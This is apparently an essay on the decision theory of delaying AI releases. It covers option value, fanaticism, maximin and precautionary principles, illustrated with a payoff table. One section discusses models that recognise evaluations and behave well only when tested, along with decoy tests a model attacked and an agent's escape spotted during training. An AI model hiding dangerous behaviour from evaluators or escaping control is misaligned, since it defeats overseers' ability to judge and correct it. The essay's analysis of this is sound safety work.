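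The argument depends on a safer stage following. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an economic reason to expect one. As people become richer, they value extra consumption less and their lives more, so they will give up more consumption for safety. In their model, the hazard rises at first, while people are too poor to afford much protection, and later falls. It falls fast enough for humanity to have a chance of surviving indefinitely only if γ is above 1. In their illustration, with a present hazard of 0.1% a year, the chance of long-run survival is about 65%. Jumping ten years ahead in all technologies would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

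Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue against slowing all technology, and their argument applies less well to a pause in AI alone. They acknowledge that delaying a dangerous technology while others advance may reduce risk, and that their result is not an argument against regulation. Their argument also assumes that governments respond to danger roughly as they should.

The result can reverse if the danger comes from developing new technology rather than from having it. Suppose the hazard rate is proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power ζ. Doubling the speed multiplies the annual hazard by 2^ζ but halves the time needed to reach a given level of technology, so without any change in policy the total risk is multiplied by 2^(ζ−1). The total risk stays the same if ζ = 1 and doubles if ζ = 2. People who want to slow AI down because safety researchers cannot keep up are in effect claiming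 that ζ is above 1, though nobody has measured it.

### Ten million years of delay

Bostrom (2003) considers future generations on a much larger scale. He estimates that our local supercluster of galaxies has about 10¹³ stars, and supposes that each could support 10¹⁰ people. Each second that humanity delays settling the supercluster would then mean the loss of more than ten trillion potential lives. Bostrom nonetheless puts reducing existential risk ahead of speed, because galaxies last for billions of years. Even a long delay wastes only a small fraction of what is available, while extinction loses all of it. If the future could last a billion years, a delay of ten million years would lose 1% of it. He concludes that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over ten million years.

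The conclusion rests on several premises:

- Future lives would be worth living, and creating them is good in the same way as improving the lives of people who already exist.
- The value of many lives adds up, at least roughly, without a limit.
- A life counts for the same, or nearly the same, whenever it is lived.
- A civilisation that survives the present danger will probably last for a very long time.
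- The delay does not itself make extinction more likely.
- The right choice is the one with the highest expected value, even when the probabilities are very small.

Bostrom says his conclusion would still hold with some discounting of the future, provided the discount rate were extremely low. Suppose a delay raises the chance of survival from 90% to 91%. At a discount rate of 1% a year, this improvement justifies a delay of at most about 13 months.

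The assumption that waiting is safe matters just as much. If the background risk of extinction is 0.1% a year, waiting ten years adds about one percentage point of risk, which cancels a safety gain of the same size. Even someone who cares only about humanity's survival should therefore reject a long delay that adds little safety, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument implies.

### Whether the danger will pass

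In a 2022 working paper, *Existential Risk Pessimism and the Time of Perils*, the philosopher David Thorstad objects that arguments like Bostrom's work only if existential risk falls to a very low level and stays there. Many people who worry about existential risk think the chance of catastrophe this century is high. If it remains high in later centuries, humanity will probably not last long enough for its future to have astronomical value, so surviving this century gains less than it seems to.

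Suppose every century is equally valuable and the risk this century is 20%. The table shows the value of reducing this century's risk by one percentage point, for different levels of risk in later centuries.

| Risk in each later century | Expected length of the future if humanity survives this century | Value of one percentage point less risk now |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 500 years | 5 years |
| 1% | 10,000 years | 100 years |
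| 0.1% | 100,000 years | 1,000 years |
| 1 in 10 million | 1 billion years | 10 million years |

If the risk stayed at 20% per century, eliminating this century's risk would add only one century to civilisation's expected future. Bostrom's figure holds only if the risk later falls to about one in ten million per century. Later centuries might have far more people, which would make each percentage point of risk reduction more valuable, but a larger population does not by itself make a civilisation last longer.

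People who accept Bostrom's conclusion usually reply that humanity is in a "time of perils", a limited period in which it can destroy itself but has not yet learned to prevent that. Settlements on other planets might survive a war or disease on Earth, although a hostile AI could presumably follow them. According to Trammell and Aschenbrenner, Thorstad complains that people have mostly asserted the time-of-perils hypothesis without a strong defence. They offer their model of rising safety spending as that defence, and believe it withstands his criticism of an earlier draft. The model shows how the risk could fall towards zero if governments act well, but not that they will. Even a small chance of a billion-year future would dominate an expected-value calculation, so the argument then depends on how one treats small chances.

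### Accepting minute chances

In the release table, delay saves 950 if the system is dangerous, and the developer should delay once the probability of danger exceeds 2.1%. If extinction is at stake and delay saves 20 billion, the threshold falls to one in a billion. Any probability above zero justifies delay if the possible loss is large enough. Philosophers call this fanaticism: for any guaranteed outcome, however good, and any probability above zero, however small, some gain is large enough that a chance of it at that probability is better than the guaranteed outcome.

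A 5% risk of extinction from AI is large enough that a case for delay based on it does not require fanaticism. But a single developer has to consider how much its own delay would change that risk, and a delay of a few weeks might change it by less than one in a million.

In *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2024), Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas show how hard it is to avoid fanaticism. A dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each exchange looks good, since it multiplies the prize by ten and barely lowers the chance of getting it. After 50,000 exchanges, the person has a chance of about 2 in 10²² of living another 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, and will otherwise die at once.

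One way to avoid this outcome is to refuse an exchange at some point. Someone who refuses because no prize would be large enough must hold that no improvement in the prize can make up for a tiny reduction in the chance of winning. The other way is to reject transitivity, a basic principle of rational choice, and deny that the last ticket must be better than the first if each is better than the one before.

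### Ignoring them or limiting their value

A simple alternative is to ignore all probabilities below some threshold, such as one in a million. The result depends on how one divides up the possibilities. A system with a one in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe is above the threshold, but if there are 20 equally likely ways for it to happen, each has a probability of one in 2 million and the rule lets the developer ignore them all. Grouping them together avoids this, but the threshold still fails when many people act. If 10,000 developers each take an independent risk of one in 2 million, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 0.5%.

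Another method is to put an upper limit on value. The utility functions that make Jones's planner cautious limit how much one person can gain from consumption, but not the value of having more people. To avoid fanaticism, the total must have a limit too. Suppose a world with n good lives has the value 1 − e^(−n/K), where K is 100 billion. If a trillion people have already lived well, one more good life adds about 1/22,000 as much value as it would in an otherwise empty world. The value of saving people today then depends on how many lived well in the distant past.

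In *In Defence of Fanaticism* (2022), Hayden Wilkinson argues that people who reject fanaticism face this kind of difficulty in general. Whether they choose a safe option or a long shot may depend on how good life was in ancient Egypt, which neither option can affect. If they try to avoid that dependence, they may have to prefer one option while knowing that they would prefer the other whatever they learned about the past. Wilkinson concludes that fanaticism is easier to accept than these consequences. Others take the same arguments to show that no theory of very small probabilities is satisfactory. It seems reasonable to trust any theory here less than the ordinary judgement that a developer should not give up a large, certain benefit for a one in a quintillion chance.

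### Small chances on both sides

Accepting fanaticism does not by itself imply that a developer should delay, because delay could also cause a catastrophe. Let p be the probability that release would cause a catastrophe which delay would prevent, and q the probability that delay would cause an equally bad one. Delay might do so by letting a more careless developer take the lead, or by leaving humanity without AI in time to stop an engineered disease. When the loss is 20 billion, delay is better if p exceeds q by more than about one in a billion. The developer should therefore delay if p is 3 in a billion and q is 1 in a billion, but release the system at once if the two are reversed. The difference of 2 in a billion is worth 40 in expected value, twice the loss from a needless delay in the release table, so the decision depends on which of the two tiny guesses is larger.

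Bostrom's 2003 paper uses small probabilities to argue for both safety and speed. A total utilitarian, who counts all possible future lives, should choose safety over speed if it even slightly raises the chance of eventual space settlement. Bostrom also considers the person-affecting view. He thinks it would be unwarranted to put present people's chance of living long enough to share in space settlement below 1%. If they could live for billions of years, even a lower chance could make their expected benefit astronomical. This is a reason for speed, though they would also have to survive the technology.

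In *Cluelessness* (2016), Hilary Greaves examines our ignorance of long-run effects. Helping someone across a road may change when later children are conceived, and so who lives in the future, but there is no reason to expect the results to be good rather than bad. It seems fair to let such possibilities cancel out. Greaves thinks other cases are harder. An aid programme that saves children's lives may also change the size of the population, and there are specific reasons to expect long-run benefits and others to expect harm. Nobody knows how to weigh these reasons, and treating them as exactly equal would be arbitrary. If they were equal, a slight extra benefit on one side would settle the matter, but it does not.

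Delaying AI is usually one of the harder cases, because there are specific arguments both that it would make the long-run future safer and that it would not. If the reasonable ranges for p and q overlap, expected value gives no single answer, which is one reason to consider rules that don't use probabilities. The ranges can be narrow enough not to overlap, for example when tests find that a model attacks other computers and engineers know how to fix the fault. There is then direct evidence that a delay of a few weeks would reduce one danger, while the ways it could lead to extinction are mostly speculative. A proposal to stop all AI development for fifty years is harder to assess, because its indirect effects could easily be larger than the direct one.

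## Waiting in order to learn

A delay can be worthwhile even if nobody fixes anything in the meantime, because the developer may learn whether the system is dangerous before having to decide whether to release it. The extra value of keeping a choice open until more is known is called option value. Claude Henry identified it in a 1974 paper on decisions about developing natural areas, as did Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher the same year in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*.

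Suppose a company wants to flood a valley for a dam, and nobody yet knows how much people will come to value the valley. If the authorities wait and the valley turns out to matter little, they can still build the dam. If they build now and the valley turns out to be precious, they cannot get it back. A calculation that ignores what they might learn therefore makes building now look better than it is. This holds even for an authority that has no dislike of risk and simply maximises expected value. (Economists often say "quasi-option value", because an older concept of option value does depend on risk aversion.)

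Waiting is not always right, however. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke 1980) argues that an investor should make an irreversible investment only when the cost of deferring it exceeds the expected value of the information gained by waiting.

### A delay that repairs nothing

In the release table, a delay gives the developer time to repair a dangerous system. Suppose instead that nobody can repair the system. Releasing it after the delay then yields 80 if it is safe and −1,000 if it is dangerous, and the developer can still withhold it for a payoff of zero.

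Let the probability of danger be 5%, and suppose that a test during the delay catches a share d of dangerous systems and never fails a safe one. The developer withholds any system that fails. The expected value of delay is

0.95 × 80 − 0.05 × (1 − d) × 1,000 = 26 + 50d.

| Option | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Release now | 45 |
| Delay without new information, then release | 26 |
| Delay with a test that catches 60% of dangerous systems | 56 |
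| Delay with a perfect test | 76 |

Delay is better than immediate release when 26 + 50d exceeds 45, so the test must catch more than 38% of dangerous systems. Bernanke's rule gives the same threshold, because deferring the release has an expected loss of 0.95 × 20 = 19 and the information is worth 50d, which exceeds 19 when d is above 38%.

False alarms reduce the value of waiting. If the test that catches 60% of dangerous systems also fails more than about 14% of safe ones, the developer should release at once. False alarms matter more here than when an alarm merely led to a delay, because the developer now loses the whole remaining benefit of a safe system, which is 80 rather than 20. Of the two alarm settings compared earlier, the one that flags 90% of dangerous systems and 10% of safe ones makes delay worth 63.4. The more sensitive setting, which flags 98% and 20%, makes it worth 59.8,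 although it was the better setting when a false alarm lost only 20.

### When waiting has option value

The argument for waiting in order to learn applies only when one choice is harder to undo than the other, more information is coming, and the later decision will depend on that information.

A release is hard to undo if copies spread or the damage is permanent. But a developer that runs a model on its own computers can sometimes withdraw it quickly. Suppose the developer would notice the danger and withdraw the system after a tenth of the damage, so the loss is 100 instead of 1,000. Immediate release is then worth 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 100 = 90, which is more than waiting for a perfect test is worth.

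In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein notes that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time is linear, and distinguishes two more useful meanings. A harm may take away later choices, or it may destroy something irreplaceable, such as a species. His precautionary principle for irreversible harm relies mainly on the loss of later choices. Regulators who do not yet know how likely or how large such a harm is should be willing to pay for the ability to prevent it later, but only up to a limit. In the example above, the information from a perfect test is worth 50, so a delay that costs 19 is worthwhile and one that costs 60 is not. Even when nobody expects to learn anything, the loss of something irreplaceable can justify caution because of how bad that loss would be.

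Delay has no option value if nobody can resolve the uncertainty, as the OECD's *Cost‑Benefit Analysis and the Environment* points out. In the example, an uninformed delay yields 26 instead of 45. A developer that proposes to wait should therefore be able to name the experiment or observation it is waiting for.

Even accurate information has no value if it cannot change the decision. Suppose a weak test flags 60% of dangerous systems and 45% of safe ones. An alarm raises the probability of danger from 5% to 6.6%. Releasing the system after the delay has a positive expected value whenever that probability is below 80/1,080, or 7.4%, so the developer should release it whatever the test shows. Commercial pressure can also make a good test useless. If a test catches 60% of dangerous systems but the developer ignores half of its alarms, only 30% of dangerous systems are stopped. Delay then has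 an expected value of 41, which is lower than that of releasing at once.

Developers can also choose how widely to release a system at first. Suppose a developer can give more customers access later but cannot take access away. Giving no one access now then leaves it the most freedom. In such a case, *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) says an irreversibility effect exists if the prospect of better information lowers the best share of customers to give access now, or leaves it unchanged.

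Arrow, Fisher and Henry established the effect for all-or-nothing choices and for benefits that rise in proportion to the amount chosen, but economists have disagreed about how far it extends. In a model by Larry Epstein, a firm buys machines before it learns the price of its product and hires workers afterwards. The prospect of learning the price may lead the firm to buy more or fewer machines, depending on how easily workers can replace machines and on the returns to scale. Narain and colleagues argue that this is only an apparent exception, because buying less does not always preserve more flexibility. They consider the real exceptions somewhat special and probably unimportant in practice. If they are right, the prospect of learning is usually a reason to start small when a release is hard to reverse.

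### Learning by waiting and learning by use

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models a technology that makes many sectors of the economy more productive but that people might misuse. Because society learns about the risk over time in this model, the best policy is to adopt the technology gradually, typically at an increasing pace. Suppose, for illustration, that the technology has a 5% chance of being dangerous, and that each year of research has a 50% chance of revealing any danger not yet found. If no danger appears, the probability falls to 2.6% after one year and 1.3% after two. As it falls, uses that were too risky at the start become acceptable one after another.

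They also find that if the damage is large and proportional to the technology's productivity, faster growth in that productivity makes slower adoption optimal. A more productive technology offers larger benefits but also does more damage when someone misuses it. In the release table, immediate release has an expected value of −10 when the probability of danger is 10%. If the benefits and the damage both double, this becomes −20, so the case for waiting is stronger for the more powerful system.

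Firms adopt the technology at the wrong pace when they do not bear all of the damage it causes. A rule that treats all sectors alike helps, but is generally not the best option. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* reports that the tentative conclusion favors slower deployment, with a tax on machine learning and restrictions on its use in particular sectors.

The economist Joshua Gans argues in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (2025) that if regulators learn about harms from real-world use, faster adoption generally brings both the benefits and the evidence sooner. The argument is stronger if society can reverse adoption. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of his work, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to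 assess in a laboratory. In a commentary, *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans recommends more small-scale experiments instead of a pause, so that people find harms while they can still limit them.

The release table's figures can illustrate the value of such an experiment. Suppose laboratory tests reveal nothing, but a trial with a tenth of the customers would expose any danger before the other nine-tenths got access. If the system is safe, the trial yields 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 80 = 82. If it is dangerous, the trial causes a tenth of the damage of a full release, for a value of −100. The expected value is 0.95 × 82 − 0.05 × 100 = 72.9, compared with 45 for a full release and 26 for a delay without information.

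This assumes that a small trial does little damage. That is plausible for a system that gives bad homework help, but not for one that could copy itself to other computers during the trial. If a dangerous system does its full damage even in a trial, the trial's expected value is 0.95 × 82 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 27.9, well below that of a full release.

The two models therefore lead to different advice mainly because they rest on different assumptions about how learning happens. Acemoglu and Lensman's advice fits dangers that researchers can discover without widespread use, especially if the damage is permanent. Gans's advice fits harms that appear only in use, grow with the number of users and stop when the developer withdraws the system. One AI system can pose both kinds of danger. OpenAI's release of Astra roughly followed this division, with wide access for general use and narrow access for advanced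 hacking.

### A policy instead of a date

A developer can run several tests and decide after each result whether to continue. Suppose each round catches 60% of the dangerous systems that have passed so far, never fails a safe one, and lowers a safe system's value by another 20. When the probability of danger is q, another round prevents an expected loss of 600q and causes one of 20(1 − q). It is worth running when q is above 20/620, or 3.2%.

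If the probability starts at 5%, passing one round of tests lowers it to 2.1%, and the developer should release the system. If it starts at 10%, it falls to 4.3% after one round and 1.7% after two, so the system should have to pass twice. If it starts at 50%, no number of rounds is enough, because the delays eliminate the benefits before the tests lower the probability enough. In all these cases, the developer can say in advance what it will do after each result, but it cannot name a release date, because it would withhold a system that failed a test.

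Bostrom builds a larger model of this kind. His formula for the best launch date assumes that the developer knows the initial risk, but in the testing model, the risk when a superintelligent system first becomes available could be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, all equally likely. Safety work lowers it over time, quickly at first and then more slowly. Each time the work has cut the risk by another 20%, the developer runs a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to the risk at that moment.

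The developer then updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, which here means multiplying the probability of each possible risk level by the chance that a system with that risk would have produced the observed result, and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one. Applying this to Bostrom's seven levels gives the following averages:

| Test results | Estimated risk if launched then |
|---|---|
| No test yet | 50% |
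| One pass | 24% |
| One failure | 64% |
| Two passes | 13% |
| Two failures | 56% |

Safety work alone, without any tests, would have lowered the estimate to 40% by the time of the first test and 32% by the second. Passing both tests lowers it to less than half of that 32%. Failing both leaves it higher than it was before the work began, even though the system has become safer, because the developer has learned that the system was probably very dangerous at the start.

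Bostrom finds the best policy by working backwards from the end of a long period. At each step of 0.05 years, he compares the value of launching immediately with that of waiting and perhaps seeing another result. Under the best policy, the developer usually launches after a short delay, within a year or two. If the system started with a high risk, repeated failures make the developer wait longer.

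Bostrom compares this policy with the best fixed pause for a developer that has the same initial uncertainty but runs no tests. Testing raises expected utility in some scenarios by bringing the launch forward and in others by lowering the risk at launch. The gains are small in percentage terms, partly, he says, because the tests he assumes are infrequent and insensitive. A system with a 10% risk passes each test 90% of the time and a system with a 20% risk passes 80% of the time, so the tests mostly identify terrible systems. He adds that tests are valuable only if the people in charge are willing and able to act on the results. Real tests may be worth more than those in the model, because they can show researchers what to fix.

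### Models that recognise a test

These calculations assume that a system behaves in a test as it would in use. Language models sometimes write in their reasoning, before acting, that a scenario looks like a test. A dangerous model that recognised a test and behaved well only during it would pass.

Suppose the test would catch 60% of dangerous systems if none of them recognised it. If a third of the systems it would have caught do recognise it and behave well, it catches 40%, just above the 38% needed to justify the delay. If half do, it catches 30%, and delay is worth less than immediate release. Immediate release is better in that case only because the probability of danger is still 5%. If the developer takes the model's ability to deceive evaluators as a sign that danger is more likely, withholding may become the best option.

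A system's ability to recognise tests most weakens conclusions drawn from repeated testing. Suppose again that 5% of systems are dangerous and that each test independently catches 60% of the dangerous systems that remain. After ten passes, the probability that a system is dangerous is about one in 180,000. But if half of the dangerous systems recognise every test, the probability is still 2.6% after ten passes or even a hundred. Bostrom's model treats test results as independent once the risk is known, so it also overstates the evidence of safety from a series of passes when a system can recognise every test.

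In OpenAI's decoy tests, GPT‑5.6 Sol often attacked the decoys and Astra never did. Astra may be less inclined to attack, or it may be better at spotting decoys; the results fit either explanation. Sol's attacks are harder to dismiss, although a model may attack a target it believes is fake when it would leave a real one alone.

Tests can still reveal faults that a model does not hide, as OpenAI's tests of GPT‑6.1 Astra did. Evaluators can make tests harder to recognise by copying real tasks closely, and compare the results with records of actual use. OpenAI learned of the escape on 20 September from monitoring a real training run. This favours Gans's view that some evidence comes only from use, but the agent had already reached the internet by then.

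### What a delay makes irreversible

Delay also causes irreversible losses, such as the deaths of patients whom a medical system would have saved. The table includes these in the loss of 20 from delaying a safe system, and critics of delay can reasonably argue that 20 is too low. If the loss were 50, the expected loss from deferring the release would be 47.5, and the test would have to catch 95% of dangerous systems to justify the delay.

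However, although deaths during a delay are permanent and count fully against waiting, they do not prevent the developer from releasing the system afterwards. Losing a technical lead does remove later options. Suppose a rival may release a similar system without testing it while the developer waits, and the public then gets the same result as from an uninformed delay, worth 26. With a test that catches 60% of dangerous systems, waiting is better than immediate release only if the chance of such a rival release is below about 37%.

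Pausing too early can even remove the option of pausing later. Bostrom warns that people may decide the first pause was pointless and refuse another when it would help. Hardware and algorithms may also keep improving during a pause, so that AI advances in a dangerous leap when the pause ends and people have had less experience with weaker systems.

The prospect of restrictions can also discourage useful work. Gans (2024) cites research by Galasso and Luo, who found that patenting on medical implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability. The comparison with AI is loose because product liability is different from a pause, but it suggests that a developer or regulator should count the projects people abandon while waiting for a decision, as well as the products that arrive late.

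## Guarding against the worst case

The calculations about waiting all needed a probability of danger. A developer without a figure it trusts can use maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the release table, the worst outcome is −1,000 for release, −50 for delay and 0 for withholding, so a developer following maximin would withhold the system whatever the probability of danger. Even if that probability were one in 10,000, which would give release an expected value of 99.89, the developer would still withhold the system for a payoff of zero.

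The sizes of the payoffs hardly matter either, because maximin needs only a ranking of the outcomes from worst to best. Withholding would still be the maximin choice if delay could lose only 1 and might gain a million.

Unlike the ranking by expected value, maximin's recommendation also depends on the baseline from which payoffs are measured. Suppose the developer records every payoff as a change from releasing the system on schedule. Release then scores zero whether the system is safe or dangerous. Delay scores −20 if the system is safe and 950 if it is dangerous, and withholding scores −100 and 1,000. Maximin now selects release, because its worst score is the highest of the three, although the ranking by expected value has not changed. A defender of maximin therefore has to apply it to the outcomes themselves rather than to gains and losses measured from a plan.

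### Weak and strong precautionary principles

Maximin is one way to make the precautionary principle exact. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* summarises the basic idea of that principle as "better safe than sorry". Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, counts more than twenty definitions and compares three of increasing strength:

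- **Weak.** Under the Rio Declaration of 1992, where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures.
- **Strong.** The Wingspread Statement of 1998 calls for precautions against any threat of harm to health or the environment. It does not mention their cost, and it places the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.
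- **Super-strong.** Brent Blackwelder, president of Friends of the Earth, told a US Senate committee in 2002 that governments should prevent an activity with uncertain but significant risks until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur.

Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, distinguishes a weak form of the precautionary principle, on which uncertainty is not a reason against taking precautions, from a strong form, on which it is a reason for taking them. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) rejects such a scale, arguing that several precautionary practices in navigation cannot be ranked as weaker or stronger than one another.

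Under the Rio principle, a developer could not reject a delay merely because nobody had proved its system dangerous, but it would still have to ask whether the delay justified the loss. Blackwelder's version forbids release while any doubt remains. Kaivanto notes that this is stricter than proof beyond reasonable doubt, which corresponds to a probability above 99%. If a system with a 5% initial probability of danger twice passed the earlier test, which catches 60% of dangerous systems and never fails a safe one, it would be more than 99% likely to be safe. Blackwelder's version would still forbid its release even after ten passes, because some doubt would remain.

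Maximin also disregards how unlikely an outcome is, but it compares the worst outcomes of all the options, including the precaution. If withholding a system could also end in disaster, maximin might favour releasing it, while Blackwelder's version would still forbid release.

A milder burden of proof, which asks developers to show safety to some fixed standard short of certainty, has the practical advantage of encouraging them to study the risks. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that someone who has to show that an activity is safe has a reason to investigate it, while someone who may continue until others prove harm might prefer not to.

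### The case for maximin

The legal scholar Matthew Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, applies maximin to AI, the rule of choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. He imagines scientists who tell a regulator that a new technology could do enormous harm to civilians. They cannot quantify the risk, but most researchers in the field expect the technology to be dangerous. Tokson argues that waiting for a precise figure would be reckless, and that governments have not waited for one on climate change or pandemics. He holds that policymakers can use maximin when a technology poses a nontrivial risk of catastrophe and the probabilities are uncertain. He considers AI a prime example, and supported SB 1047, a proposed Californian law with basic safety requirements for developers of advanced models.

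Tokson's argument may not need maximin. According to Tokson, a majority of AI experts in a recent survey put the chance of human extinction or something equivalent at 10% or more. He also thinks people can estimate the risk by multiplying three probabilities: that someone builds AI more capable than humans, that its goals conflict with human interests, and that it then drives humanity to extinction. Anyone who accepts 10% can compare expected values instead of using maximin. With the payoffs in the release table, delay then has an expected value of 67 and release −10. Basic safety requirements also wouldn't strictly satisfy maximin, because they make a catastrophe less likely but still possible.

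The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defends the rule only for a limited set of cases. Drawing on John Rawls, he considers maximin reasonable when four conditions hold, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives as follows:

- Nobody can know how likely the outcomes are, or any estimate is extremely insecure.
- The people deciding care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
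- The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
- The outcomes under consideration are realistic.

Gardiner's everyday example is insurance. The premium is a small loss for most people, while an uninsured fire could ruin them.

In the release table, a loss of 1,000 may well be unacceptable. But to care little about gains above zero, a developer would have to regard all the benefits of its system, including any lives it saved, as unimportant. The conditions also give little reason to prefer withholding to delay. Delay can lose at most 50, and if people could bear that loss, delay has no unacceptable outcome. Gardiner's argument therefore supports ruling out immediate release more than it supports withholding.

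Martin Peterson has proposed a rule that removes every option with any chance of an outcome below some fixed level, and leaves the choice among the others to a different rule. If the level is −100, the rule excludes immediate release. Of the other two options, delay has the higher expected value unless the probability of danger is above 61.5%. At a probability of 1%, the expected value is 89 for release and 78.7 for delay, so the developer gives up about 10, much like an insurance premium, whereas under maximin it would give up all 89.

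### Costs, lost benefits and new risks

Cass Sunstein argues in *Maximin* that maximin is generally a bad guide to regulation because it is likely to reduce well-being. Removing the worst case can be very expensive and can mean giving up very large gains. Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, gives the example of a heart drug that will probably save thousands of lives over ten years. Trials show that the drug is safe, but experts see a 0.001% chance that they have missed a serious long-term problem that would harm millions. A regulator following maximin would have to reject the drug, even though the expected number of people harmed would be 50 if the worst case meant harm to five million.

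A defender of the rule could reply that the drug fails Gardiner's conditions, because its benefits matter and someone has estimated the risk. But a rule that applies only where precautions give up almost nothing would settle few real disputes, because hardly anyone objects to such precautions against catastrophe. It would not apply to a long delay of a useful AI system, which gives up more than that.

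Precautions can also create risks. Governments phased out CFCs, gases used in refrigerators, to protect the ozone layer. Kaivanto notes that some substitutes were toxic to laboratory animals and others cost many times more, which slowed the spread of refrigeration in poorer countries. The phase-out may still have been right, but a regulator who looked only at the ozone layer would have missed these effects. Sunstein adds that a society facing many uncertain hazards could not afford to apply maximin to them all. After paying to remove one possible catastrophe, it might have nothing left to prevent a lesser disaster with a 90% chance of happening.

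The best cases deserve attention too. Sunstein calls these "miracles", outcomes of extraordinary value whose probability is low or unknown, and suggests that they may be the mirror image of worst cases. If nobody knows any probabilities, it is hard to justify considering only the worst outcome. Phillips-Robins cites Jacob Gersen and Adrian Vermeule, who conclude that in such conditions maximin is "equally rational" as maximax, the rule of choosing the option with the best possible outcome. In the release table, that option is release. An advocate of maximin can answer that losing everything is worse than missing a miracle, but that is a value judgment that requires at least a rough idea of how large the gains and losses are.

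Sunstein nevertheless finds the rule attractive under four conditions:

- The worst case is very bad and not improbable.
- The worst case is highly improbable, but so bad that removing it may still be best in terms of expected value.
- Nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes, as under Knightian uncertainty.
- The probabilities may have a "fat tail", meaning that very bad outcomes are more likely than usual.

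When either of the first two holds, an ordinary cost-benefit comparison may give the same answer as maximin. For example, withholding has the highest expected value in the release table when the probability of danger is 70%. It would also be best at 1% if a dangerous system did damage of 20,000 whether the developer released it now or after a delay.

Fat tails are harder to deal with. As Phillips-Robins explains, a UN climate panel's estimate implies a 5% chance that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by more than five degrees. If the probabilities follow a bell curve, warming above about six degrees is very unlikely. If they have a fat tail, there is more than a 1% chance of warming above ten degrees. The 5% figure is the same in both cases, but the damage would be very different. Similarly, someone who knows that an AI system has a 5% chance of causing a serious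 accident may have little idea how bad the worst accidents could be. This is a reason for more caution than a single estimate would justify. Sunstein warns that the choice remains difficult under fat tails or Knightian uncertainty when removing the danger would be very expensive or would mean giving up very large gains.

Phillips-Robins goes further, agreeing with decision theorists that every choice implies a probability. The philosopher Jon Elster doubted that such probabilities are worth acting on. He wrote that one could get a political scientist to state the probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but that nobody would base a decision on the number. Phillips-Robins replies that the remedy for poor estimates is better estimates, and that precautionary rules of thumb are just as open to bias. This seems right for a model that engineers can test, where even a rough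 range of probabilities may settle the choice. It is less convincing for the effects of AI over several centuries, which more closely resemble Elster's example.

### Adding a scenario

Suppose the release table also included a scenario in which a rival releases a dangerous system unless the developer releases its system immediately. In that scenario, immediate release would yield 50, while delay and withholding would each yield −1,200.

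| Option | System is safe | System is dangerous | Rival fills the gap | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 100 | −1,000 | 50 | −1,000 |
| Delay | 80 | −50 | −1,200 | −1,200 |
| Withhold | 0 | 0 | −1,200 | −1,200 |

A developer that follows maximin would now choose release, even if the new scenario had a probability of one in a trillion. If the probability is 5% for a dangerous system and 0.1% for the new scenario, the expected value of delay falls only from 73.5 to 72.2, while that of release stays at about 45. Release would have the higher expected value only if the new scenario's probability were above about 2.3%. Evidence about how rivals behave therefore matters to a developer that compares expected values, but not to one that follows maximin and has already listed the scenario.

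Either side can change maximin's recommendation by adding a scenario worse than those already considered. Suppose an opponent of release adds one in which release leads to a loss of 1,500 and the other options lose nothing. Maximin then rejects release again, but it does not choose between delay and withholding, since both could lose 1,200. Some versions of the rule break ties by comparing the next-worst outcomes, which favours withholding.

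If every option could end in human extinction, comparing their worst cases gives no reason to choose one over another. Phillips-Robins makes this point about pandemics. Many policies would make a terrible pandemic less likely, but none would make it impossible, so a policymaker can't choose between them by asking which one rules out the worst case. The same is true of AI as long as several developers are working on it, because a company that withholds its own system cannot rule out a catastrophe caused by another company's.

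### Deciding which scenarios count

The usual repair is Gardiner's requirement that scenarios be realistic, and the simplest way to apply it is to set a minimum probability. If the developer ignores anything below 1%, this excludes the rival scenario, and withholding is again the maximin choice. But the developer then never chooses delay, the obvious compromise. It releases the system at a 0.9% probability of danger and withholds it at 1.1%, giving up an expected value of about 88.

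Phillips-Robins objects that the right threshold should differ between risks. A 0.01% risk of an accident at a nuclear power plant might be acceptable, while a 0.001% risk that a new pathogen escapes from a laboratory might not. Setting such thresholds requires estimating how likely and how bad each outcome is, and someone with those estimates might as well compare costs and benefits directly.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher David Resnik replaces a numerical threshold with scientific arguments that a threat is plausible, such as precedents, analogies and agreement with what people already know. In the rival scenario, this might mean naming the rival and showing that it has a comparable system, weaker safeguards and a reason to release sooner if the developer waits. Such a test excludes the most fanciful scenarios, but reasonable people will disagree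 about the rest, and including a single scenario can still reverse the decision.

Another philosopher, Daniel Steel, adds the test that a precautionary principle should not rule out the precaution it recommends. Withholding the system fails this test if the rival scenario counts as a serious threat. Steel would then raise the standard of evidence for every threat until the contradiction disappears. The developer should hold back if the evidence that the system is dangerous is much better than the evidence for the rival scenario, but no standard can separate the two threats if the evidence for each is about equally good.

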